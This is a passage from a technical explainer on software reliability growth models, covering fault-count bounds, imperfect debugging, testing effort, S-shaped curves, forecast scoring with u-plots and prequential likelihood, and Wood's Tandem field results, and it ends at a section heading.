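With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the bound is 0.037 failures per hour, or one every 27 hours. The program would reach it only if every fault had a rate of exactly one failure per 1,000 hours.

In the mixed program from the earlier example, the true failure intensity after 500 hours is about 0.020 per hour. The bound is 0.074, nearly four times too high, while the equal-rate curve fitted to the first 100 hours gives 0.00008, more than 200 times too low.

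Bishop and Bloomfield drop the assumption of equal rates but keep the other assumptions of the fixed-fault models, including immediate repair and an unchanging pattern of use. If a fault typically causes d failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound becomes d times larger. Field data only partly agreed with the theory. One generation of Tropico-R telephone switches sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound required, while Musa's System 1 at times failed more often than the bound allowed. Bishop and Bloomfield attribute such violations to changes in how people used the software.

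The bound also requires N, which engineers cannot get from the discovery curve. They can estimate it separately, for instance from the program's length and the usual number of faults per line. For several of the field comparisons, Bishop and Bloomfield took 1.5 times the number of faults already known. An underestimate can make the bound false, and even a correct figure may make it too high to be useful. Adding the thousand one-in-a-million faults to a program that had 100 raises the true failure intensity by at most 0.001 per hour, but raises the bound at 1,000 hours from 0.037 to 0.40.

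The formula is more informative when solved for the initial number of faults. Under the same assumptions, a program that still fails once every ten hours after 1,000 hours of testing must have started with at least 272 faults. Here too, the test record gives a minimum number of faults but no maximum.

The rates in a real program usually cover a wide range, and Bishop and Bloomfield work out the case in which each tenfold band of rates contains the same number of faults. If that number is 2.3k, the failure intensity after any testing time t is k/t. The logarithmic model gives the same result after enough testing. Brady, Anderson and Ball make a related argument that a program's total failure rate falls only about as fast as 1/t. After testers remove most of the faults in one band, an equally full band of rarer faults remains, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total testing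 time.

The constant k can be large. Miller reports that Littlewood examined the data Musa and Okumoto had used and found that the current time between failures was at best about a hundredth of total testing time. For the more reliable programs it could be less than a thousandth. Even at one hundredth, a program needs 100,000 hours of testing, or more than 11 years of continuous running, before it averages 1,000 hours between failures.

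## When repairs, new code and linked discoveries break the model

Giving each fault its own failure rate corrects only one of the early models' unrealistic assumptions. Developers also make faulty repairs and add new code. Testers work unevenly and learn as they test, customers use the program differently from testers, and one discovery often leads to another. Each of these can distort the estimate of remaining faults, and the direction of the error varies.

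### Repairs that fail or add faults

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined repairs made after release to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled repairs were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39 percent. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, describe repairs that fix one feature but break another.

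Goel and Okumoto extended the Jelinski–Moranda model to allow for failed repairs. Let p be the chance that a repair works. After i − 1 failures, developers have removed about p(i − 1) faults, so the failure rate before the i-th failure is

φ(N − p(i − 1)) = pφ(N/p − (i − 1))

The right-hand side is the ordinary Jelinski–Moranda rate for a program with N/p faults and a detection rate of pφ. An analyst who ignores failed repairs will tend to estimate N/p instead of N. If a program starts with 100 faults and 80 percent of repairs work, the model will estimate a total of about 125. After 50 failures, about 60 faults remain, but the model gives 75. Its forecast of the failure rate is still correct because its estimated detection rate is too low by the same factor. Leaving repeat failures out of the count removes the error, if engineers can recognize them.

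Repairs that add faults require a total that can grow. Karanta gives a general equation for Poisson models of this kind:

m′(t) = b(t)(a(t) − m(t))

Here a(t) is the number of faults that developers have put into the program by time t, including any that testers have since found, and b(t) is the detection rate. Suppose that b is constant and every repair has a chance β of adding a fault. Then a(t) = a + βm(t), and the solution is

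m(t) = a/(1 − β) · (1 − e^(−b(1−β)t))

This is the Goel–Okumoto curve with a larger total and a lower detection rate. *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huang, Kuo and Lyu, 2007) cites a study by Ohba and Chou in which about 14 percent of repairs introduced new faults. At that rate, a program that starts with 100 faults eventually yields 116. Ohba and Chou found that the usual models still applied but with somewhat different parameter values, as the formula predicts.

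The formula also implies that β cannot be estimated from the failure record, because changes in a and b can always offset a change in β. Huang and colleagues fitted a model with a constant β to 328 faults from a database program and estimated that repairs added about one new fault for every 100 removed. They concluded that the effect tends to be minor, but the fit does not support this, since a β of 0.14 would produce the same curve. Measuring β requires checking the repairs themselves, as Yin and colleagues did.

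### New code during the count

In 1997, Wood compared the models' assumptions with practice at Tandem and reported that new code added during system testing can increase the total number of defects. Karanta notes that most projects add features almost throughout testing. Online services may update their software every day or week, and *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* points out that they therefore never have a fixed total number of defects. Retraining a language model can likewise change its flaws while testers are still counting them.

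The direction of the error depends on when the new code arrives. Suppose a program has 180 faults and testers find a third of those present each month. They find 60 in the first month. Developers then add a feature with 30 more faults, and testers find 50 of the 150 now present. The two-period formula estimates from the counts of 60 and 50 that 250 faults remain, but the correct number is 100. If the feature had arrived after the second month, the counts would have been 60 and 40, and the formula would have estimated 80 remaining faults when there were 110.

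*Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists several models with growing totals. In one by Yamada, the total rises in a straight line, a(t) = a(1 + αt), and the expected number of discoveries is

m(t) = a(1 − α/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + αat

The first term levels off, while the second keeps rising. Suppose that a program starts with 100 faults, developers add two a day and each fault has a 5 percent chance per day of being found. The number of undiscovered faults eventually settles at 40, when testers find two a day, as many as developers add. If the chance were 1 percent, testers would still end up finding two a day, but 200 faults would remain undiscovered. A steady rate of discovery in such a program measures how fast developers add faults and doesn't show how many are left.

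Fitting a separate curve to each batch of code would help, but analysts would need to know which batch contained each fault. Wood found it very hard to tell when a programmer had made an error. Code that once worked can also become defective when the code around it changes. Tandem therefore counted defects against the release in which people found them, accepting that some belonged to earlier releases.

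### Uneven effort

The earlier holiday example showed that a drop in testing hours can look like a shrinking supply of faults. Extra hours can hide a supply that is shrinking. If testers of the 180-fault program, without the new feature, double their hours in the second month, they find about 67 faults after finding 60 in the first. The rising counts give no finite estimate of the total, although only about 53 faults remain.

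A testing-effort function, W(t), corrects for this by replacing time with the cumulative effort spent by time t. The Goel–Okumoto curve becomes

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−rW(t)))

where r is the detection rate per unit of effort. The correction works only if the unit of effort is a good one. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while more sophisticated tests took 24 hours and usually put more stress on the software. Wood tried calendar time, number of tests and processor time, and only processor time gave credible results.

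If nobody recorded the effort, or the analyst wants to forecast beyond the record, W(t) needs a formula. Huang and colleagues compare a Rayleigh curve, in which the rate of effort rises to a peak and then declines, with a logistic curve, which is similar except early in the project. Both level off at a fixed total effort. If that total is 1,000 hours and r is 0.001 per hour, the discovery curve flattens because testing has stopped, and 37 percent of the faults are never found.

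Testing can also change abruptly, for instance when a second team joins or the first team gets a new tool. A change-point model uses one detection rate, b₁, up to time τ and another, b₂, afterwards. For times after τ, the expected number of discoveries is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁τ − b₂(t − τ)))

Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar (2023), in *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point*, combine a change point with corrections for testing effort and imperfect debugging. A change point is easiest to defend when project records show what changed and when. If analysts choose the change point τ by looking for a bend in the curve, they may mistake a chance fluctuation, or a real shortage of faults, for a change in testing.

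### Testers who start slowly

Many discovery curves are S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. In *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi explain that testers are unfamiliar with the program at first and become more effective with experience, but eventually only the harder faults remain.

Yamada's delayed S-shaped model produces this pattern by splitting each discovery into two steps. Testers first observe a failure, then isolate the fault behind it. Let f(t) be the expected number of faults that have caused a failure and m(t) the expected number isolated. If both steps happen at the same rate b,

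f′(t) = b(a − f(t)) and m′(t) = b(f(t) − m(t))

The first equation gives the familiar f(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)). Putting this into the second and multiplying both sides by e^(bt) gives

(m(t)e^(bt))′ = ab(e^(bt) − 1)

Integrating from zero, when testers have isolated nothing, leads to

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

The slope of this curve is ab²te^(−bt), which starts at zero. The slope's derivative, ab²(1 − bt)e^(−bt), is positive before t = 1/b and negative afterwards, so the curve is steepest at that inflection point. By then, testers have isolated about 26 percent of the faults.

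The same curve follows from a single step in which the detection rate rises from zero towards b as b²t/(1 + bt). A good fit therefore can't show whether testers were learning or tracing failures to faults took time. The distinction matters for the next release, when an experienced team may start quickly but tracing may take as long as before. Huang and colleagues note that testers may not improve much within a single development cycle.

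Ignoring a slow start makes the estimated total too high. Suppose a program has 100 faults and follows Yamada's curve with b = 0.1 per day. In three successive ten-day periods, testers isolate about 26, 33 and 21 faults. After the second period, the Goel–Okumoto model gives no finite total, because the second count is higher than the first. Fitted to all three periods, it estimates about 290 faults in total and 210 remaining, when only 20 remain.

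### Testing that differs from use

Even a perfect test record covers only the testers' operational profile. Suppose a program has two features, reports and imports, with 50 faults in each. Each fault causes failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour while someone is using its feature. Testers spend 90 percent of their time on reports, and customers spend 90 percent of theirs on imports.

| Hours of testing | Report faults left | Import faults left | Failures per hour in testing | Failures per hour for customers |
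|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 30 | 0.035 | 0.27 |

After 500 hours, testers see a failure about every 28 hours, but a customer would see one about every 4 hours. Engineers sometimes multiply the test failure rate by a fixed factor to estimate the rate in ordinary use. No fixed factor would work here, because the correct factor rises from 1 to almost 8 during the test.

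One solution is to choose tests in proportion to expected use. Another is to record hours and failures separately for each feature, estimate a failure rate for each, and weight each rate by the time customers spend on that feature. Both require an operational profile, which Karanta describes as tedious to determine and often difficult to know in advance. Customers also differ, so a single profile may not suit them all.

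At Tandem, Wood used the estimated number of remaining defects as an upper limit on the number of different failures customers could encounter, rather than converting failure rates. This limit does not depend on how customers use the program, but it relies on the less certain estimate of remaining defects.

### Linked discoveries

One fault can hide others. If a program crashes whenever someone opens the import screen, testers can't find any of the faults behind it. The discovery curve may level off as they run out of faults elsewhere, which makes the estimated total too low. The curve may then climb again once developers repair the crash.

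Ohba's inflection S-shaped model describes a program in which repairs gradually expose hidden faults. Its expected curve is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + ψe^(−bt)), where ψ = (1 − r)/r

and r is the fraction of faults that testers can detect at the start. If r is 1, every fault is detectable and the curve is Goel and Okumoto's. If r is 0.2, discoveries speed up until testers have found 37.5 percent of the faults. The curve has an inflection only when fewer than half of the faults are detectable at the start.

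Discoveries can also arrive in clusters. A tester who finds one mishandled date may search for other date errors and find three more that afternoon. Karanta notes that the conditions that trigger a failure tend to recur close together, which can produce clusters even without such a search. Pai mentions modelling frameworks that allow for dependence between failures.

Clusters make the counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. If an average of 40 faults arrive as ten independent clusters of four, the standard deviation of the count is about 13 instead of 6, because each missing or extra cluster changes the count by four. If the true averages for two successive periods are 60 and 40, the second count has about a one in forty chance of equalling or exceeding the first when faults arrive independently, and nearly a one in five chance when they arrive in clusters of four. An analyst who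 assumes that these clustered faults are independent will report confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

Analysts can compare the scatter of the counts around the fitted curve with the scatter expected from a Poisson process, and widen the limits accordingly. If the variance is four times the Poisson variance, the limits should be roughly twice as wide. Measuring the scatter requires counts from many periods. Analysts can instead count each cluster as one discovery, but then they need a rule for deciding which reports belong together.

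### The price of extra parameters

Most of these corrections add at least one unknown to a model whose two original unknowns were already hard to estimate. If testers find 60 faults in one period and 40 in the next, a model with a constant detection rate estimates a total of 180. If the detection rate may change between the periods, any total of 100 or more fits exactly. A total of 100 would mean testers found 60 percent of the faults in the first period and all the rest in the second. A total of 1,000 would mean they found 6 percent in the first period and about 4 percent of the remainder in the second.

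Longer records help only partly. Huynh fitted several models to three published records of 461, 203 and 46 failures. In some of the models, the detection rate rises during testing, and one parameter sets its final level while another sets how quickly it rises. Ohba's inflection model assumes these two parameters are equal. Making them equal changed the forecasts by more than 5 percent in 17 of 18 comparisons.

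The shape of the curve can be just as uncertain. For the record with 46 failures, the fitted curves had zero, one or two inflections, depending on the model. Huynh also used simulated data to test a procedure for determining the true number of inflections. For 200 delayed S-shaped records with the inflection close to the boundary of the observation period, the procedure gave a definite answer in only 22 cases, and 11 of those answers were wrong. The simulations averaged either 100 or 500 failures per record, more than many real projects have.

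Prior knowledge can make the estimates steadier. Gokhale and colleagues describe a method by Caruso that restricts the total in the inflection model to a range chosen in advance, but Berchenko's objection to capping the total applies to this method too. Records of failed repairs and code changes, like records of testing hours, are more useful because they replace unknown parameters with data.

At Tandem, Wood compared nine models and found that the simple Goel–Okumoto curve gave the most stable estimates and the best predictions of remaining defects. But Wood had to adjust the data or the technique for each release, and used a two-stage model for the second and third.

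## How competing predictions are scored and corrected

Tandem could compare nine models because it had later releases and customer reports to check them against. Early researchers rarely made such comparisons. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) describes 1970s papers as proposing a new model and then checking how well it fitted a small dataset. That check is weak because the analyst chose the parameters to match the same data.

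### A good fit with a bad forecast

Musa's System 1 shows how misleading a good fit can be. The table compares two models fitted to the system's first 100 failures. One is the Jelinski–Moranda model, with Abdel-Ghaly's estimates of 106 faults and a detection rate of 0.000067 per second. The other is Duane's model, which came from hardware engineering in 1964 and in which the expected number of failures rises as a power of time.

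| | Jelinski–Moranda | Duane | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by 10,000 seconds | 52 | 47 | 49 |
| Failures by 20,000 seconds | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Failures by 30,000 seconds | 92 | 84 | 90 |
| Failures by 40,000 seconds | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Average gap after failure 100 | 2,500 seconds | 810 seconds | 724 seconds |

The last recorded figure is the average of the next 20 gaps. The Jelinski–Moranda curve stays within three failures of the record throughout, while the Duane curve is 11 failures too low at 20,000 seconds. But the Jelinski–Moranda forecast was more than three times too long, and Duane's was close. A forecast depends on the curve's slope at the end of the record, whereas fit is measured over the whole record, most of which is old by the time anyone needs a forecast. Two curves can pass near the same points and still have very different slopes.

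A formal test of fit would not solve the problem because, according to Abdel-Ghaly, even the simplest growth models are too complicated for conventional tests. The usual large-sample theory also fails for many of them, because a program with a finite number of faults can produce only a finite number of failures.

### Forecasting one failure at a time

Because different models can give very different answers about the same program, *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) offers tools that let users choose a model for each application. It does not try to find the model that is best in general.

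The tools need a series of forecasts, each made without the observation later used to score it. For System 1, Abdel-Ghaly fitted each model to the first 35 failures and used it to forecast the wait for the thirty-sixth, then added the actual wait to the data and refitted the model to forecast the thirty-seventh. Repeating this up to failure 136 gave 101 forecasts per model. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis applied the procedure to 18 records of gaps between failures and 11 records of failure counts, some of which were made by regrouping the gaps.

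This procedure tests what Abdel-Ghaly calls a prediction system, which consists of the model, the method of estimating its parameters and the method of turning those estimates into a forecast. A realistic model can still forecast badly if its parameters are poorly estimated.

### The u-plot

Each forecast is a whole distribution, F̂ᵢ(t), which gives the probability that the next failure will arrive within time t. Once the failure has happened, the analyst puts the observed time into the distribution that the model predicted for it:

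uᵢ = F̂ᵢ(tᵢ)

If the model gave a 30 percent chance of a failure within six hours, and the program failed at exactly six hours, u is 0.3. When the forecasts are correct, the u-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30 percent of them should be below 0.3 and about half below 0.5.

Suppose that a model forecasts five successive waits, each with an exponential distribution. For an average of m hours, u is 1 − e^(−t/m).

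| Forecast average (hours) | Observed wait (hours) | u |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.30 |

Four of the five u-values are below 0.35, so the program is failing sooner than forecast and the model looks too optimistic. A u-plot shows the proportion of values at or below each one. Correct forecasts should give points close to the diagonal. Here the proportion reaches 0.8 at a u-value of 0.34, so the plot lies 0.46 above the diagonal. The largest vertical gap, which is 0.46 here, is called the Kolmogorov distance.

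Five failures are too few to reject the model, though. Even if all five forecasts were perfect, chance would produce a distance this large between 15 and 20 percent of the time. With 101 perfect forecasts, the distance would exceed about 0.135 only 5 percent of the time.

On System 1 the distance was 0.19 for the Jelinski–Moranda model and 0.14 for the Littlewood–Verrall model. The Jelinski–Moranda plot was above the diagonal everywhere, so its forecasts were too optimistic, while the Littlewood–Verrall plot was below it almost everywhere, so its forecasts were too pessimistic. Abdel-Ghaly suggested that the truth lay between the two, probably nearer to Littlewood–Verrall, and that a cautious user should prefer that model because it was unlikely to overstate the program's reliability.

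Users of growth models still disagree about how much the u-plot can establish. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Littlewood (2025) recommended it as a kind of absolute assessment of one model's accuracy, and Jones (2025) replied that the idea needs larger datasets to validate it. Jones's objection does not apply to the basic test, since correct forecasts must mathematically give evenly spread u-values. The objection is stronger against using past u-values to correct future forecasts, because that works only if a model keeps making the same kind of error.

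### The y-plot

Sorting the u-values discards their order. A model that is too pessimistic early in a test and too optimistic later can therefore have a reasonable u-plot, because the two errors partly cancel. The y-plot looks for such a trend. It begins by transforming each u-value:

xᵢ = −ln(1 − uᵢ)

If the forecasts are correct, the x-values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. When the forecast is exponential, x is the observed wait divided by the forecast average. The analyst adds up the x-values in their original order and divides each running total by the final one. If the forecasts are correct, these ratios should rise steadily from 0 to 1.

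Suppose the first five of ten waits last twice as long as the forecast average and the other five last half as long. The first five x-values add up to 10, out of a total of 12.5, so the plot reaches 0.8 after the fifth wait, when it should be at about 0.5.

System 1 shows a trend of this kind. Up to about the ninetieth failure, 24 of the Jelinski–Moranda model's 55 u-values were above 0.5, close to the half that correct forecasts would give. After that, only 10 of 46 were. Most of the model's optimism came late in the test, when a manager would have been considering release. The model's y-plot bends after the ninetieth failure, but its Kolmogorov distance of 0.12 was not significant at the 10 percent level. Abdel-Ghaly noticed the change by plotting the u-values in order.

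### The prequential likelihood ratio

Miller devised a deliberately bad forecasting rule to show that a model can pass both tests and still be useless. The rule estimates the average length of the next gap from only the previous two. In System 1, after gaps of 100 and 10 seconds, it estimated an average of 55 seconds, but the next gap lasted 1,071. Five failures later, after gaps of 6,150 and 3,321 seconds, it estimated about 4,700, but the next gap lasted 1,045. The errors balance because they go in both directions. The rule's distances were 0.078 on the u-plot and 0.069 on the y-plot, both better than those of the Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall models.

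The prequential likelihood exposes the rule. The name, from the statistician Philip Dawid, combines "predictive" and "sequential". If f̂ᵢ(t) is the probability density that a model forecast for the i-th wait, the prequential likelihood is the product of the densities at the times that actually occurred:

PL = ∏ f̂ᵢ(tᵢ)

A high prequential likelihood means the model kept giving high probability to what happened next. Dividing one model's prequential likelihood by another's gives the prequential likelihood ratio. Dawid showed that if this ratio grows without limit, it discredits the model in the denominator.

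In the five-failure example, the original model's densities multiply to 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. A rival model that forecast an average of eight hours every time would score 16.0 × 10⁻⁸, a ratio of about 1.8 in its favour. The rival model does better on the four short waits but worse on the 20-hour one. This ratio is very little evidence, and five more failures could easily reverse the ranking.

A forecast that is consistently too long or too short puts the observed times in the tail of its distribution, where the density is low. The same happens when a forecast jumps about while the program's reliability is changing smoothly, as Miller's does. By failure 135 of System 1, the ratio was more than a million to one in favour of the Jelinski–Moranda model over Miller's rule, and about 390 billion to one in favour of the Littlewood–Verrall model over Miller's rule.

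The prequential likelihood also penalizes forecasts that change too slowly. Abdel-Ghaly first measured variability directly, by adding up the proportional changes in the predicted median. The Jelinski–Moranda median moved by about 10 percent on average from one forecast to the next, and the Littlewood–Verrall median by about 3 percent. Unlike these figures, the prequential likelihood can distinguish random noise from a real change in the program, such as a bad repair, because it compares the forecasts with the failures that followed.

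The comparison between those two models changed direction more than once on System 1. After 75 failures, the ratio favoured Littlewood–Verrall by about 10 to 1. After 95 it favoured Jelinski–Moranda by 6.5 to 1, and after 115 it favoured Littlewood–Verrall again, by more than 500 to 1. An analyst who stopped at failure 95 would have chosen Jelinski–Moranda, which did much worse over the rest of the test.

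### Results on two records

The next table gives results for five of the ten prediction systems that Abdel-Ghaly compared. System B10 is a record of 86 failures, the first 30 of which were used to start the forecasts. The "odds" are the prequential likelihood ratio in favour of Littlewood's 1981 model, which scored highest on both records.

| Model | System 1: u-plot distance | System 1: odds | System B10: u-plot distance | System B10: odds |
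|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0.19 | 7,300 | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.15 | 1,300 | 0.27 | 4,900 |
| Littlewood | 0.08 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 0.14 | 33 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| Duane | 0.16 | 50 | 0.21 | 11 |

The Jelinski–Moranda model did very badly on System 1 but almost as well as the best model on B10. Duane's model made the better forecast after failure 100 but was too pessimistic over System 1 as a whole. These results support Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues' decision to judge models afresh for each program.

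Goel–Okumoto was the worst of the ten models on B10, which is odd because it has the same expected curve as Jelinski–Moranda and the two gave similar forecasts on System 1. The shape of the curve cannot explain why their results differed on B10, so the difference must come from how the parameters were estimated or the forecasts formed. The computer search used for estimation did not finish normally on B10 for either Littlewood's model or Littlewood–Verrall, so a published ranking of models partly reflects the software that fitted them.

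A similar check works when the data are failure counts per period. Abdel-Ghaly regrouped the System 1 data into 55 periods and forecast the number of failures in each of the last 42. The score is the sum of the squared forecast errors, each divided by the forecast count, and should be about 42 if the forecasts are correct. It was 109 for the Jelinski–Moranda model and 36 for Littlewood–Verrall, so the first model's problems were still visible after regrouping.

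Later researchers proposed many more models, but Littlewood judged in 2025 that these had improved accuracy only very slightly. In Littlewood's view, it was often enough to apply several existing models to the same record and score them, although published data remained scarce.

### Correcting the next forecast

A u-plot can also be used to repair the forecasts that it shows to be wrong. Suppose that a model's forecast F̂ differs from the true distribution F in a consistent way, so that

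F(t) = G(F̂(t))

for some function G. If the program fails within the time to which the model gives a 33 percent chance in half of all cases, then G(0.33) is 0.5. G also describes how the u-values are distributed. The chance that u is at most x is the chance that the program fails by the time when F̂ reaches x, and this is G(x). The u-plot is therefore an estimate of G.

*Recalibrating software reliability models*, by Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), turns this into a procedure called recalibration. Before each new forecast, the analyst estimates G from all the u-values so far and replaces F̂(t) with G(F̂(t)). In the five-failure example, the sorted values are 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.74. One simple estimate sets G to 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 at these values and joins the points with straight lines, so G is 0.5 at the middle value, 0.33.

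Now suppose the model forecasts an average of 22 hours for the sixth wait, with a median of 15.2 hours. It gives a 33 percent chance of a failure within 8.8 hours. The correction raises this chance to 50 percent, so the new median is 8.8 hours. A reliable correction needs far more than five values, but the arithmetic is the same.

The method works with any model that produces a distribution, and the analyst doesn't need to know why the model is wrong. Brocklehurst and colleagues reported improved predictions in simulations. Users can also check for improvement on their own data, because the corrected forecast uses only past failures and can be scored with the same tools. Computing its prequential likelihood requires a smooth version of G, because the corrected density is the original density multiplied by G's slope, and the slope of a curve made of straight lines jumps where the lines meet.

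Recalibration corrects a consistent error but does not remove noise. For the System 1 data, Abdel-Ghaly proposed applying an early form of the method to the Littlewood–Verrall model or a close relative of it, because both gave biased but steady forecasts. Littlewood's model had little bias but more noise, so recalibration would have improved it less.

The method also depends on the errors keeping the same pattern. Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, said only that it helps "in certain circumstances", and System 1 shows how it can fail. After 90 failures, 31 of the Jelinski–Moranda model's 55 u-values were at or below 0.5. A correction based on them would have predicted that about 56 percent of later gaps between failures would be shorter than the model's median, but 78 percent were. The correction would have removed only a small part of the model's optimism just as that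 optimism became serious.

New u-values would gradually have changed the estimate of G, but the older ones would have slowed that change. Discarding older values makes the correction respond faster but leaves fewer values for estimating it. The same difficulty arises when testers change their methods or developers add a large block of new code, since the old errors may bear little relation to the new ones.

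### Forecast scores and the number remaining

All these tools score forecasts of the next failure by comparing them with the time at which it occurs. Testing never reveals the number of remaining faults, so neither a u-value nor a correction can be calculated for it. Recalibration therefore changes the probability of a failure within the next hour but not the estimated total number of faults.

Nobody could check the Jelinski–Moranda estimates of the total number of faults in System 1, and they kept rising as testing continued. The model estimated 55 faults after 40 failures, 77 after 60, 99 after 80, 106 after 100, 119 after 110 and 133 after 120. The estimates implied that 6 to 19 faults remained, and each time testers went on to find more than the estimate implied.

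A model that scores very well on its forecasts may be no better than others at estimating the total number of faults. On B10, the odds between Littlewood's model and Littlewood–Verrall were only 1.2 to 1, although only Littlewood's model assumes a finite total. On System 1, Littlewood's model had the best forecasts of the ten, but it estimated such a large total that its forecasts were almost identical to those of a related Poisson model. Forecasts over a longer period would test the models more severely, as the field comparisons in the next section do, but even those comparisons include only the faults that someone eventually finds.

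Huynh's audit of November 2026 similarly distinguishes the shape of the fitted curve over a stated period from the shape of the process that produced the failures. In the earlier IBM example, Huynh fitted a curve to 30 failures over 14 days and forecast 19.1 more in the following week. Testers recorded 16, a difference well within chance variation. But one good weekly forecast is little evidence for the inflection that appears only when the curve is extended to 21 days, or for the curve's predicted final total of 99 faults, more than twice the 46 failures recorded by day 21.

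Huynh's software reliably counted the inflections in fitted curves. In the main test it certified the number in 169 of 174 valid cases, all correctly, and returned no answer in the other five. The fitted curves were a much less reliable guide to the shape of the underlying process. When Huynh simulated 1,000 failure records from processes of known shape, the fitted curve had the wrong number of inflections for 355 of them.

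A more cautious procedure refitted the models to 100 simulated copies of each record and kept every number of inflections that remained possible. For 500 of the 1,000 records, it ruled out none of the possible numbers. The 11 wrong answers described earlier are about 1 percent of all the records, but half of the 22 definite answers the procedure gave in their group of 200.

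## How well the models have predicted software defects

Few companies have published both a forecast of their software's remaining defects and the number later found. In those cases, forecasts for the next stretch of testing were often useful, but estimates of the total number of defects were much less reliable. Some of the accurate estimates of the total came from analysts who chose the model or fitting method after seeing the results.

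### Four releases at Tandem

Wood recorded weekly processor hours and new defects during testing of some of the products in four Tandem releases. The counts include only the more serious defects, since testers seldom reported the others. To protect confidential figures, Wood rescaled all the data so that Release 1 had 100 defects in 10,000 hours. The rescaling doesn't affect the comparisons below, but it hides the real counts, which determine how much of the variation is due to chance.

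Each week Wood refitted the Goel–Okumoto curve by least squares, which finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the cumulative defect counts. The table shows how the estimated total number of defects changed.

| Week | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | – | 163 | – |
| 10 | 98 | 203 | 93 | 84 |
| 12 | 116 | 179 | 84 (end of test) | 44 |
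| 14 | 129 | 184 | – | 46 |
| 16 | 134 | 183 | – | 48 |
| 19 | 135 | 184 (end of test) | – | 52 (end of test) |
| 20 | 133 (end of test) | – | – | – |

Wood considered an estimate stable if it changed by no more than 10 percent a week, reasoning that managers would not believe one that fluctuated widely. Most estimates became stable after about 60 percent of the scheduled weeks. Earlier estimates could be badly wrong. In week 10 of Release 1, for example, the model estimated 98 defects in total, but testers found a 99th in week 17.

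Wood then compared the final estimates with the defects that customers and Tandem's own staff found in the first year of use.

| Release | Found in testing | Predicted remaining | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four forecasts were very close. The fourth, for Release 2, was eight times too high, although the estimated total had barely changed for eight weeks. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, and Release 3 was much the same software with some additions. Wood therefore treated the two as one product that received new code partway through testing. This two-stage model adjusts the failure times to what they would probably have been if the new code had been there from the start, and it gave a much better forecast.

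These results are less impressive than they look, because Wood made some of the choices knowing the outcome. Wood writes that the need for adjustments was evident during testing, but also that the poor forecast for Release 2 prompted a closer look at it. Wood preferred least squares partly because its predictions agreed slightly better with the field results. Maximum likelihood, the more common method, would have predicted 22 remaining defects for Release 1 instead of 33, and 20 for Release 4 instead of 10. Its 90 percent confidence limits for Release 4 ran from 9 to 64.

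The first-year count also understates the number of faults left in the code. Customers found only 8 defects in Release 2 at least partly because so few used it. One year of use will also miss most faults as rare as those in Adams's IBM data. The Goel–Okumoto curve tends to miss them too, so a forecast can match the first-year count while both are below the true number of faults.

### The choice of model and clock

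The nine models gave widely different estimates of the total number of defects in Release 1. At the end of testing, the Goel–Okumoto model estimated 133 and the delayed S-shaped model estimated 102. A year later, 134 defects were known. Ten weeks into testing, the delayed S-shaped model had estimated a total of 71, although testers had already found 75. Littlewood's 1981 model, which had the best forecast scores on both System 1 and B10, estimated 462. The excess over 134 might be an error, or it might include rare faults that nobody encountered in the first year.

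The unit of time also affected the estimates. When Wood measured testing time for Release 4 in calendar weeks instead of processor hours, the model produced no estimate until week 15, when it estimated 457 defects. By week 19 the estimate had fallen to 85. Over the same weeks, the estimates based on processor hours rose only from 48 to 52, and the known total a year later was 51.

### The rest of the test and the total

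*Selecting software reliability growth models and improving their predictive accuracy* (2014) points out that managers need a forecast of how quickly defects will arrive to assign testers, and a forecast of the final total to decide on a release.

Wood's data show how differently a model can perform on the two. The next table uses Wood's first tabulated estimate for each release, made after 53 to 71 percent of the processor hours. The forecasts for the rest of the test, which are not Wood's own, come from the Goel–Okumoto curve that has Wood's estimated total and passes through the count for the week of that estimate.

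| Release | Forecast for rest of test | Found in rest of test | Estimated remaining | Found in rest of test and first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 23 | 59 |
| 2 | 31 | 31 | 114 | 39 |
| 3 | 17 | 7 | 109 | 27 |
| 4 | 17 | 13 | 55 | 22 |

The forecasts for the rest of the test were wrong by a factor of 2.4 at most, while the estimates of all remaining defects were wrong by factors of 2.5 to 4. For Release 2, the curve exactly predicted the next 31 defects, but its estimate of those remaining was nearly three times the number anyone found. Light use of that release explains part of the gap, but Releases 3 and 4 show the same pattern.

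### Eight models on fifty records

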